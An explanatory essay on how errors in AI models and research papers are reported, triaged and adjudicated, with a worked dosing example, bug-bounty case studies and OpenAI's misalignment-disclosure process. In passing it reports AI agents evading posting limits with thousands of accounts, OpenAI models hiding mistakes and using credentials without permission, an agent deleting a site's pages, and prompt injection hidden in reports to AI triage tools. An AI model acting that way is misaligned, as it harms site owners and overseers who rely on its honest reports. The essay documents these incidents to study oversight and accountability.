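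The form has six required fields: the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description of the flaw, its impact and the time. Reporters can give more detail by filling in up to 30 fields. The optional ones include the steps to reproduce the flaw, an identifier that helps the developer find the conversation in its logs, and statistics on how often the flaw occurs.

The required part of the FLARE-AI form is short, which is sensible for a form that anyone can use, but a complete report may therefore contain no evidence that the error happened more than once. An expert who wants a developer to take a flaw seriously should include the optional reproduction steps and error rate.

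Once the form is complete, FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests developers, security bodies and databases that should receive it. The reporter decides where it goes, and the site doesn't store a copy by default. Filling in one form could save a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting the same flaw to a dozen organisations through their separate forms could take a day or more.

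Most of that delivery did not work when the site opened as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, FLARE-AI produced a list of suggested recipients and a file that the reporter had to download and send. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part. No announcement of full delivery seems to have followed by early December.

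Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. They also accept that some recipients will need information that no single form can collect, so the developer will still have to write back to the expert.

### Coordinators and incident databases

Reports can also go to organisations that don't build models. The oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. It takes a report from the person who found the fault, contacts all affected companies, gives them time to fix it and then publishes an advisory. A company can't suppress a report by ignoring it, because CERT/CC also has it.

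FLARE-AI connects to CERT/CC's reporting platform, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC's specialists review the reports and, if they think a case warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This process suits a flaw that lets attackers steal data from several products built on the same model. But CERT/CC's own form covers only vulnerabilities, so its staff may well decide that a wrong dose in a model's answer is not their job.

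The AI Incident Database is a public record of harm involving AI, compiled mainly from news reports. Anyone can submit an entry, even anonymously. Researchers can use it to see which failures keep recurring, and developers can learn from it that something similar has happened before. But Longpre and colleagues found no process for passing its reports to the affected companies, so a pharmacist who submits an entry may still need to tell the developer separately.

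The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which tracks actual harm and situations that could lead to it. The OECD has also designed a common framework for reporting incidents. Some governments, including the Dutch, use the framework to share information internally, but it had no public submission form when Longpre and colleagues did their survey. The framework's main users are therefore officials who want to follow trends across countries.

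A dosing flaw that has not yet hurt anyone fits badly into all three. It is not a security vulnerability, it hasn't been in the news, and the pharmacist can't submit it to the OECD. The developer is still best able to fix it, so the report has to persuade a stranger there who may have no medical training.

### A report of a wrong dose

Suppose that a hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot for a child's dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen) and gets an answer more than twice as large as it should be. The pharmacist suspects that the model has read the child's weight in pounds as kilograms. To find out, the pharmacist decides to ask the same question 60 times, each time in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off. The finished report might look like this:

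| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Name and exact version of the model, used through the public website with default settings |
| Date | 2 December 2026, 14:00 to 16:30 UTC |
| Exact prompt | "A 5-year-old weighs 44 lb. What single oral dose of paracetamol, in mg, should I give for pain?" |
| Correct answer | 200–300 mg. The child weighs 20 kg, and the hospital's formulary gives 10–15 mg per kg (edition and page attached) |
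| Typical wrong answer | 660 mg, which is 15 mg × 44 |
| Frequency | Wrong in 9 of 60 runs (15%, 95% interval 8–26%) |
| Comparison | Wrong in 0 of 60 runs with "20 kg" in place of "44 lb" |
| Evidence | All 120 conversations, including the correct ones |

A developer's employee with no medical training can follow the pharmacist's report. Experts also make mistakes, and the source for the correct dose lets the employee check the pharmacist as well as the model. The pharmacist set the acceptable range before starting, so whether 310 mg counts as an error is already settled.

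The comparison with kilograms is good evidence for the suspected cause. If the unit made no difference, the chance that all nine errors fall among the 60 questions in pounds is about 1 in 700. The developer can start with how the model handles units, and can check whether the model makes the same error with other drugs.

The 15% is only an estimate, because another 60 runs would probably produce a slightly different number of errors. The 95% interval gives a range of true error rates that fit the result reasonably well. A common way to calculate it, the Wilson interval, is

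(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 60, this comes to (0.182 ± 0.096) / 1.064, or about 8% to 26%.

The developer can use the interval to decide how many runs to do when trying to reproduce the error. If the true rate is 15%, 19 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. If the rate is 8%, the same chance requires 36 runs.

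It also shows that even the low end is too high for a drug dose. A chatbot that gives one child in seven a double dose is dangerous, yet its error rate is well below OpenAI's 50% threshold for hijacked agents.

The 15% applies only to this prompt on this version of the model. It is not the error rate for all questions about doses, or even about paracetamol, because other people will word theirs differently. The pharmacist could test several wordings, but should report the result for each one separately, because a combined rate could hide that all the errors came from one odd phrase.

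### Why a screenshot is weak evidence

A genuine screenshot of a wrong answer shows that the model made an error once, but gives almost no information about how often that happens. Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot one question about doses. If it gets one answer in 10,000 wrong, 100 people could take a screenshot of a dangerous mistake, compared with 150,000 if it gets 15% wrong, and a single screenshot could look the same at either error rate.

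People also take screenshots because an answer is wrong, and they rarely post the right ones. Because the original error was selected in the same way, the pharmacist should leave it out of the 60 runs and count only answers collected after deciding to do the test. Even if the screenshot were a fair test, one error in one attempt would be consistent with any true error rate from about 2.5% to 100%.

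A screenshot may also leave out the model version and earlier messages, where someone might have told the chatbot that all weights were in kilograms. Screenshots are easy to fake, and a developer can find a conversation in its logs more easily from a link than from a picture.

### What 100 correct answers prove

Suppose the developer then says it has fixed the problem. The pharmacist runs the same prompt 100 times on the new version and gets no wrong answers. This result is encouraging but doesn't show that the error rate is zero.

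The usual 95% upper limit is the true rate *p* at which the chance of 100 correct answers in a row falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A model that still gets the dose wrong 3% of the time would therefore pass this test about 5% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate would pass 37% of the time. By the *rule of three*, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* runs with no errors is roughly 3/*n*.

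The 100 runs show that the new version is better on this prompt. If the rate were still 15%, the chance of no errors would be less than one in ten million, and even at 8% it would be about one in 4,000. But if doctors ask the question 10,000 times a year, a remaining rate of 3% would mean 300 wrong doses. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without an error. A developer can run those automatically in an afternoon, while a pharmacist spending a minute on each would need 50 hours.

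## Sorting reports when AI can write them

The pharmacist's report on the paracetamol dose is convincing partly because it took 120 conversations to produce. An AI model can now fill in the same table in under a minute, even if nobody has run the test, so the developer's staff have to find out whether the evidence is real.

Software companies call this work *triage*, which means sorting reports by validity, novelty and severity before anyone acts on them. Most of the evidence on how AI has changed triage comes from software security, where companies and volunteers have taken reports from strangers for decades.

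### The steps of triage

Staff usually look for duplicates first, because comparing a new report with old ones takes less work than testing it. In software, two reports are duplicates if one repair would fix both. This is harder to judge for a model. A parent who reports a wrong paracetamol dose and a doctor who reports a wrong ibuprofen dose may both have run into the confusion between pounds and kilograms, but nobody can be sure without testing the model on both drugs. The developer should merge duplicates but keep the count, because 50 reports of one flaw suggest that it affects many people.

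Next, someone tries to reproduce the error, which for a model can mean dozens of runs.

The third step is to rate severity. The volunteers behind curl, a program with billions of installations that transfers data over the internet, use four levels: low, medium, high and critical. Over 90% of the submissions they received in recent years were clearly below high, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project. He adds that reporters almost never understate a problem, so staff can't simply accept the reporter's rating.

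Finally, the report goes to a specialist who can judge it and arrange a repair. A specialist may need to see medical errors earlier, because an engineer can't tell whether an extra 10 mg of a drug matters.

In May 2020 a German security company told Sophos, which makes firewalls, about a serious flaw in one of its products. According to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, Sophos acknowledged the report in just over an hour, reproduced the flaw within 14 hours and released a first fix the same day. But few reports deserve that much attention. Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions to its public programme since 2017, or 19%. The rest include duplicates, false alarms and reports about products outside the programme.

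### When checking costs more than writing

Suppose that checking a report takes 30 minutes, and that AI makes reports so easy to write that ten times as many arrive:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 400 | 4,000 |
| Valid reports | 20 (5%) | 40 (1%) |
| Hours of checking | 200 | 2,000 |
| Hours per valid report | 10 | 50 |

The developer does ten times the work to get twice as many valid reports. Only 20 of the extra 3,600 reports are valid, and finding each one takes 90 hours on average.

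The result is worse if the developer doesn't hire anyone. A team with only the original 200 hours can check 400 of the 4,000 reports. If it picks them at random, it will find about four valid ones, compared with 20 before, even though more people are reporting real errors.

Finding one valid report takes an average of *t*/*v* in checking time, where *t* is the time needed to check a report and *v* is the fraction of reports that are valid. Remedies for overload have to reduce *t*, raise *v*, or share the work among more people.

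Checking AI-written reports can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in staff time. That is about $36 to check each finding, compared with about nine cents to produce it.

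### Knuth, curl and HackerOne

Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, had welcomed error reports from readers for more than fifty years when he stopped in November 2026. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) explains that AI has made his readers so productive that reports arrive faster than he can read them. He will not look at any report sent after 25 November until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book it concerns.

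Knuth looked at a random sample of recent reports and concluded that the vast majority repeated what other readers had already sent. He does not complain that AI invents errors. An up-to-date list should help with the duplicates, because readers can check it before writing to him. It won't remove the main bottleneck, which is that Knuth insists on verifying every error himself.

Knuth has also benefited from AI. In *Recent News* (2026), he credits a reader, Soojin Nam, with using Claude to find a serious bug in a program he had put online about 25 years earlier. On the same page, he lists difficult exercises in which nobody has reported a mistake, and fears that nobody has checked them properly. He asks readers to tell him if they have studied one and believe it is correct. Few channels for reporting errors collect that information. Without it, a passage that nobody has read looks the same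 as one that many people have checked.

The curl project first struggled with fabricated reports. Stenberg shows one AI-written report in which the faulty function did not exist and the crash had never happened. After a flood of such reports in 2025, he announced in late January 2026 that curl would stop paying for vulnerability reports, and the payments ended on 1 February. The project also moved its reporting to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but soon regretted it. Stenberg (2026) complains in *curl security moves again* that GitHub gave curl no way to publish invalid reports and label them as such. On 1 March, curl returned to its old platform, HackerOne, still without rewards.

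HackerOne manages the Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded scheme that has paid people for finding vulnerabilities in open-source software since 2013. On 27 March 2026, it stopped taking new submissions because it was concerned that open-source projects could no longer fix vulnerabilities as fast as people found them. In its statement, HackerOne (2026) credits AI with making discovery faster and broader, but does not blame junk reports for the pause.

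The scheme paid only after a project had confirmed, fixed and published a vulnerability, so junk reports would have been an odd reason to pause it. It gave 80% of the money to the finder and 20% to the project, which made more sense when finding vulnerabilities was the hard part.

The pause also stopped the rewards at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, because the project had no budget of its own to pay them. Its volunteers still accept and sort reports, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

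### Better reports, and more of them

The fabricated reports to curl almost disappeared in spring 2026, but the work increased. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. By May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a Stenberg post quoted by Willison (2026). During one stretch in October it received about ten a day (Stenberg's newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*).

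Ending the payments may have discouraged some of the people who sent junk, and the number of reports did drop in February. But ending them probably doesn't explain why the reports got better. In what Stenberg called an unscientific poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, which still pays for reports, said they saw the same trend. Better AI tools are a more likely cause.

Google, by contrast, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its reward programme for open-source software on 1 October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company as blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Both accounts can be true, since Google was still offering money for reports and curl was not. Neither is enough to judge the quality of AI reports in general.

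Good reports can take longer to check than bad ones. Stenberg estimates that each issue takes hours to days. If ten reports arrive in a day and each takes four hours, the project needs five people working full time to keep up. In the formula above, both *v* and *t* have risen.

A recent scan of curl shows how much the measured quality depends on the question. Anthropic offers a service that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in important open-source software, and on 5 November 2026 it sent curl 45 at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' first verdicts:

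| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's findings, 11% were real vulnerabilities and 91% were real problems of some kind. The one finding that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The 11% is low partly because curl had recently tightened its criteria for a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. Many also describe situations that no user has ever encountered, and he may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

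The maintainers are much happier with Aisle, a company whose engineers check what its AI tools find, which saves the maintainers much of that work. Over about a year, Aisle's work led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than anyone else has found. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) reports "nothing but positive experiences". An AI developer could likewise ask a hospital or university that wants to send it large numbers of model errors to do much of the checking itself.

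### AI tools that check papers

AI tools can also look for errors in research papers. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested five models on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from a preprint server after admitting a serious error. Most were in mathematics or physics. Each model read a paper and listed up to five of its worst problems. Two AI judges decided whether the list included the admitted error and whether each problem on it was real. A finding counted only if both judges accepted it.

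| Model | Found the admitted error (recall) | Reported problems that were real (precision) | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48% | 30% | $0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 35% | $0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 23% | $0.03 |
| o4-mini | 38% | 27% | $0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 36% | $0.16 |

Finding nearly half of these errors for six cents a paper is impressive, and these models date from the first half of 2025, so current ones should do better. Even a precision of 30% may be good enough. If checking each reported problem takes 30 minutes, a human would spend about 1.7 hours for each real problem found, far less than the 10 hours in the example above. But checking a step in an advanced proof can easily take a day.

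The percentages depend heavily on the judges. o3 was credited with finding the admitted error in 80% of papers when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge, but in 50% when o3 judged its own work. No human expert checked the other problems, so the precision is only a rough estimate. Precision would probably be lower for ordinary papers, because every paper in the test had a serious error to find.

Zhang and Abernethy also left out errors that a reader could not detect from the manuscript, such as bugs in code. A tool like this might have flagged the averages in "Growth in a Time of Debt", but it could not have detected the missing spreadsheet rows.

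In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can make sorting reports much easier, because nobody has to trust the AI on a step that Lean accepts. Few other fields have a comparable tool. For example, no program can confirm a child's correct dose by logic alone, so a pharmacist still has to look it up.

### Remedies and whom they shut out

Many programmes now require reporters to reproduce the problem. Firefox pays only for reports with a simple test case that its staff can run, and gives claims without credible evidence a much lower priority (Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026)). This is a good defence against fabricated reports. Sophos engineers once spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce the problem in a vivid report that turned out to be entirely made up. Sophos now wants programmes to run each reporter's demonstration automatically on a clean copy of the product before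 a human reads the report.

Requiring a working demonstration is less useful against trivial reports. Writing one used to take skill, but Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that it is now "just a prompt or two". The Anthropic scan came with demonstrations, yet most of its findings were only ordinary bugs. Rerunning a prompt confirms what the model answers but not that the answer is wrong, so a reporter could submit a reproducible answer with a false correction. The requirement also excludes a doctor who saw a dangerous answer once and has no time to run the prompt 60 more times, or a website owner whose pages an AI agent deleted.

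Requiring a small deposit, refunded only if the report is valid, would make speculative reports expensive. Suppose a programme pays $2,000 for a medium-severity flaw and 1% of a speculator's AI-written reports are valid. The speculator earns $20 per report on average, so a deposit of just over $20 removes the profit. If 5% are valid, the deposit has to be about $105.

Those sums might put off the people an AI developer wants to hear from. A pharmacist who reports a wrong dose for free would risk losing $20 with no chance of a prize, and a student or an expert in a poor country may not have $105 to spare. Reporters could protect their deposits by sending only trivial errors that nobody can dispute. The developer would gain money by rejecting valid reports, unless it gave the lost deposits to charity.

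Some programmes rely on researchers' track records instead. HackerOne gives researchers a Signal score based on the quality of their past reports. The Node.js volunteers began requiring a minimum score after receiving over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than they could handle. At first they let newcomers send a limited number, but since 19 February 2026 people without a score have had to contact a volunteer through a chat service (Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026)).

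GitHub (2026) is more lenient with beginners in its own reward programme, allowing them up to four reports while they build a record. It invites people to a better-paid programme once they have one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. A critical finding earns at least $30,000 there, compared with $10,000 in the public programme.

Track records suit people who look for faults regularly. A pharmacist might find one serious model error in a career, and Herndon was a graduate student with no publications when he found the errors in "Growth in a Time of Debt". A good record in software security is also weak evidence that someone understands medicines. And anyone can build a good record by reporting real errors that are easy to find, then use it to promote weak reports. An AI developer could accept professional qualifications in place of a record, though it would have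 to verify them.

*Limits per person* are easier to apply. The curl project now allows each contributor only two open proposed code changes at a time. A cap on open reports is fairer than a cap on the total, because a careful reporter can send another once staff have dealt with the last one. But if staff are slow, the cap blocks good reporters too. On PubPeer, where ten names posted nearly half of the early comments in Bishop's sample, a strict limit would have blocked the most useful commenters. Reporters can also get around a limit by opening more accounts, as the agents on the German wiki did when they posted under more than 3,700 names.

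Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, to spread the work. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will help. The drawback is that attackers can read about a weakness before the project has fixed it. This is less of a concern when the report is about an AI model giving a wrong dose, because an attacker can do little with that information. But publishing the conversation could reveal private details about a patient, and a junior doctor may not want to criticise their hospital's supplier under their own name.

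*AI sorting* could save the most time. HackerOne gives qualifying open-source projects free access to AI tools for triage. If such a tool kept 90% of valid reports and rejected 90% of invalid ones, it would pass on 36 valid and 396 invalid reports from the 4,000 in the earlier example. Staff could check those in 216 hours, or six hours per valid report instead of 50.

The tool would also throw away four valid reports. These might well be the most unusual ones, or those in clumsy English from people who know their subject but not how to write for the tool. A tool built on the faulty model may make the same error as that model. Dishonest reporters could test their wording on similar models until it passed, or hide instructions to the tool in their reports.

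A random sample of 200 from the 3,568 rejected reports would probably contain none of the four. The developer can better measure the loss by planting 50 confirmed reports in the queue, in varied styles and from several fields, and counting how many the tool rejects.

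## Who decides whether a report is right

Once sorting has removed duplicates and fabrications, the remaining reports need *adjudication*, which means deciding whether each one is right and what must be done about it. In science, the person who decides is usually a journal editor, who chose to publish the paper but did not write it, while in AI it is usually the company that built the model.

### How a journal handles a complaint

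Imagine that a reader tells a journal that two figures in a paper, supposedly from different experiments, contain the same photograph. COPE publishes flowcharts for editors in this position, and the usual procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The editor thanks the reader and checks that the complaint is specific enough to investigate, sometimes with a reviewer's help.
2. The editor sends the complaint to the authors and asks for an explanation, and often for the original images.
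3. If the explanation holds up, the editor closes the case or publishes a correction.
4. If it doesn't, or if nobody replies, the editor asks the authors' university to investigate. A journal can't search a laboratory's computers or interview its staff.
5. In the meantime, the editor may publish an expression of concern.
6. When the university reports back, the editor chooses a remedy and tells the reader the outcome.

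At almost every step, the editor is waiting for someone with little to gain from answering. The authors may lose a grant or a job, and the paper stays on their CVs while they look for their old files. The university has to investigate its own employees. It may have to repay research money if it finds misconduct, and either side may sue it. The editor is often an academic working in spare hours, and retracting a paper means admitting that the journal made a mistake.

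Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023) point out in *How do journals deal with problematic articles* that many journals have no procedure for problematic papers, and that editors often lack the skills and software to detect manipulated images.

Part of the delay is justified, because an accusation of fraud can end a career and authors should get time to find data from ten years ago. But the delay also helps authors who have no data, and the editor can't easily tell the two groups apart until the deadline has passed.

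### Does it help to complain in public?

Many journals have a policy of ignoring anonymous complaints, partly so that scientists can't sabotage their rivals. A critic who wants to stay anonymous may therefore have more success posting the evidence online.

The biologist Paul Brookes ran a website called Science-Fraud.org anonymously until early 2013, when someone revealed his name and legal threats forced him to close it. By then he knew of 274 papers whose problems critics had discussed in public and 223 whose problems they had raised only in private. In his 2014 analysis, 23% of the public group (about 63 papers) had received a correction or retraction, compared with 3.1% of the private group (about seven), according to Retraction Watch's *Does publicly questioning papers lead to more corrections and retractions?* That difference is much too large to be due to chance.

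But the two groups differed in more than publicity. The private complaints came in as the site grew more popular, and they may have been weaker than the ones Brookes wrote about early on. The papers in the private group were about three years older on average. The US Office of Research Integrity has a six-year limit on investigating misconduct, so universities and journals may have felt less pressure to act on older papers. Some papers in the private group might have received a notice later, though Brookes thought the group was unlikely to catch up with the public one.

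Outsiders can't check how strong the complaints were, because Brookes withheld the papers' titles and authors for legal reasons. Retraction Watch co-founder Ivan Oransky, who reviewed the study, was uncomfortable judging it without them. Publicity probably makes journals more likely to act, as it seems to have done with Google and the liver summary, but the sevenfold difference is a poor estimate of its effect.

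### How often journals act

Ortega and Delgado-Quirós studied a much larger set of public complaints, PubPeer comments up to January 2020. They removed the automatic comments and sorted 17,244 papers by what the commenters had alleged. Then they searched PubPeer, PubMed and the Retraction Watch Database for any correction, expression of concern or retraction. Commenters had alleged something that would deserve such a notice in 14,290 cases, and journals had published one in 21.5% of those cases.

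| What commenters alleged | Papers | Papers with a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism, fake peer review and other publishing fraud | 1,698 | 29.4% |
| Honest errors | 408 | 21.1% |
| Manipulated images or data | 10,989 | 20.5% |
| Flawed methods | 1,195 | 19.2% |
| All four | 14,290 | 21.5% |

Plagiarism may top the table because an editor can confirm it by comparing two texts. Deciding whether someone doctored an image often requires the original files, which only the authors have. Editors also disagree about how to handle suspected image manipulation. Papers accused of manipulation received corrections (10.1%) about as often as retractions (9.8%).

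The 21.5% figure doesn't measure the share of real errors that journals correct, because some of the accusations must have been wrong. PubPeer doesn't check whether its commenters are right, and Ortega and Delgado-Quirós sorted the papers by keywords in the comments, a method that agreed with manual sorting 88% of the time. But even if only half the accusations were right, and every notice went to a paper that deserved it, journals would have acted on just 43% of the valid complaints.

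Journals may also still have been working on the newer cases. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós extended a straight-line trend from older papers to estimate that 34% of the troublesome papers published in 2019 will eventually get a notice. The forecast is rough because the line is based on a limited number of years.

The response also varied by journal. The Journal of Biological Chemistry had published notices for 38% of its troublesome papers, PLOS ONE for 36%, and Oncotarget for 13%.

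Whether an article deserves a notice from the journal is a matter of judgement. Wager and Veitch decided that nine articles in their sample of PubPeer comments might need action from the journal. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós used the same classification but counted 31, because they included all the honest errors and problems with methods. Journals had published five notices, so their response rate was 56% by the first count and 16% by the second.

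Journals are much more likely to act on a paper once an official body has ruled against it. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós cite three studies of papers condemned by formal investigations, in which journals had published notices for 73%, 83% and 90%. By contrast, when Elisabeth Bik and colleagues inspected images themselves, journals retracted only about 10% of the papers with demonstrated manipulation. Official cases probably have stronger evidence on average, which would explain some of the difference. The rest may be because editors can rely on a university's verdict if the authors sue. Even after a formal investigation, 10% to 27% of papers across the three studies had no notice.

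### Why commented papers take longer to retract

Alison Abritis and colleagues found that the time from publication to retraction was 655 days for papers without PubPeer comments and 939 days for papers with them. The comments may not have caused this nine-month difference.

The retraction came 939 days after publication but only 278 days after the first comment, so nobody commented for roughly the first 660 days.

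Papers that stay up longer also have more time to attract a comment, which would produce a gap even if comments had no effect. Imagine 200 papers, of which journals retract half after 300 days and half after 1,000. Commenters find papers at random, reaching 20% of them within 300 days and 50% within 1,000 days:

| | With a comment | Without a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted after 300 days | 20 | 80 |
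| Retracted after 1,000 days | 50 | 50 |
| Average time to retraction | 800 days | 569 days |

In this example, the papers with comments took 231 days longer to be retracted, although no editor read the comments. To find out whether comments speed up or slow down retraction, a researcher would have to take unretracted papers of the same age, some of which have just received their first comment, and follow both groups from that day. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because commenters tend to pick the worst papers.

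Ortega and Delgado-Quirós estimate that journals take 541 days after a comment to retract a paper and 296 days to correct one, while PubPeer's dashboard gives a median of 10 months for retractions. These figures leave out papers on which journals never acted, so a journal that ignored four complaints out of five and settled the fifth in 10 months would have an average delay of 10 months.

### Ten publishers, ten standards

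*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions published since 1997. The last column below gives expressions of concern as a share of all notices recorded for each publisher.

| Publisher | Retractions per 10,000 papers | Median days from publication to retraction | Expressions of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 17.7 | 41 | 0.0% |
| ACM | 5.7 | 189 | 0.3% |
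| Hindawi | 320.0 | 480 | 0.2% |
| Elsevier | 4.0 | 558 | 7.7% |
| Springer Nature | 9.1 | 643 | 8.5% |
| IOS Press | 283.8 | 651 | 0.1% |
| Taylor & Francis | 6.5 | 758 | 7.8% |
| SAGE | 5.5 | 818 | 27.3% |
| Wiley | 6.2 | 940 | 2.2% |
| PLOS | 26.8 | 1,568 | 15.4% |

A high retraction rate can mean that a publisher is strict or that it accepted a lot of bad papers. Hindawi and IOS Press rank highest for retractions because they retracted papers in bulk after organised groups had corrupted their peer review. Retraction delays are also hard to interpret because they are measured from publication, so they include both the time critics took to notice a problem and the time the publisher took to rule on it.

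IEEE, an engineering society, appears to retract papers very quickly, which Oppenlaender takes as evidence that large-scale retraction doesn't have to be slow. But 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions (94%) came with little or no information about the reason. Deciding quickly is easier when you don't have to explain the decision, and readers can't judge whether IEEE got these cases right.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) better illustrates how much the standard matters. It describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", whereas COPE recommends retraction when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable. ACM published 347 of its 354 retractions in a single quarter of 2021, nearly all over compromised peer review at conferences. None of its recorded retractions were for plagiarism or duplicated images. Oppenlaender thinks the high threshold is the most likely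 explanation, though ACM's authors may behave better or ACM may be worse at finding problems. If the threshold is the reason, a critic with the same evidence could get a paper retracted at one publisher but not at another.

Publishers rarely reverse a retraction. The data include 98 reinstated papers, 86 of them published by Elsevier. A publisher with no reversals may have made no mistakes or never reconsidered a case.

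### Conferences that cannot force a correction

Machine learning researchers publish their most important work at annual conferences, where the process for correcting papers is weaker still. According to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper, and no way to attach a correction or make authors withdraw the paper. The committee that accepted the paper has usually disbanded by the time anyone finds the mistake.

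Schaeffer and colleagues cite a paper on privacy that won an award at the ICML conference in 2022. Other researchers replied that its method was no more private than a simple alternative, and that its proof assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite a widely used OpenAI paper that gave an exact formula for how far one method of choosing a model's answers shifts them from its usual ones. The formula was actually an upper limit, and they know of no attempt to redo the studies that relied on it.

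One proposal is for conferences to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where reviewers would judge criticism of earlier papers. Reviewers would check that a critique is correct, deals with a central claim, tries to improve the record and concerns an influential paper. They would also check whether the criticised authors knew about the objections and had a chance to answer. Accepted critiques would link to the original paper, as corrections do.

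The criticised authors would take part in the review. They have a stake in the outcome, but they know the work best and are the most motivated to find errors in a refutation. Refutations can be wrong too: Schaeffer and colleagues describe one whose authors first reported that a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise the claim.

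A track like this would be much better than an argument on social media, where the person with more followers often wins. But the original authors would still be free to change nothing, and the track would exclude small errors in obscure papers by design. The case for it also depends partly on anecdotes, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, and several of these are disputes in which they were the critics.

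### When the developer is the judge

An AI developer makes the product, publishes it, holds the evidence and decides whether a complaint is valid, roles that a journal keeps separate. Under OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, for example, the company's security team validates a report and determines how severe the problem is. When the British charities complained about health summaries, Google's own clinicians reviewed the examples.

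It makes sense for the developer to check a report first, because it has the logs and an outside judge would have to ask for them.

A developer has a conflict of interest when it judges reports about its own model. If it agrees that a wrong dose is a flaw, it may have to delay a product, warn users or defend a lawsuit. Staff can reach a convenient answer without lying, by deciding that the prompt was unusual, that the answer was right for some readers, or that the problem is real but not severe. Each of these is sometimes true, so outsiders will find it hard to recognise a biased ruling, especially if the developer doesn't give its reasons.

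Letting developers judge reports about their own models is a bigger problem for some kinds of error than for others. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a drug and the developer rejects the report, anyone with a reference book can show that the developer is wrong. But behaviour can also be an error because the developer didn't intend it, and only the developer knows what it intended. Unless it published its intentions beforehand, it can describe almost any embarrassing behaviour as expected.

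### OpenAI's framework

On 16 September 2026, eleven days after acknowledging the incident on the German wiki, OpenAI set out a procedure for judging and publishing cases of *misalignment*, in which a model's actions or aims differ from what its developers intended. OpenAI called its earlier disclosures of such cases too ad hoc, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026).

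Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, with no fixed deadline reported |

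An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, although security, legal obligations and duties to other companies can delay the details. It says it favours disclosure even when it isn't sure a case matters.

This is an improvement on having no procedure. Twelve business days is much faster than the 541 days that journals took to retract a paper after a comment. Letting any employee start a case is also sensible, because an engineer who notices something odd may not work on safety.

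The weak point is the slowest track, which has no fixed deadline. Fried and Sabin report that it will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. Both the wiki and the break-in at Hugging Face would fit that description, so the incidents that affected other people would probably have had no fixed deadline. Fried and Sabin also mention no deadline for choosing a track, so a case could wait to be assigned one before the six or 12 days begin.

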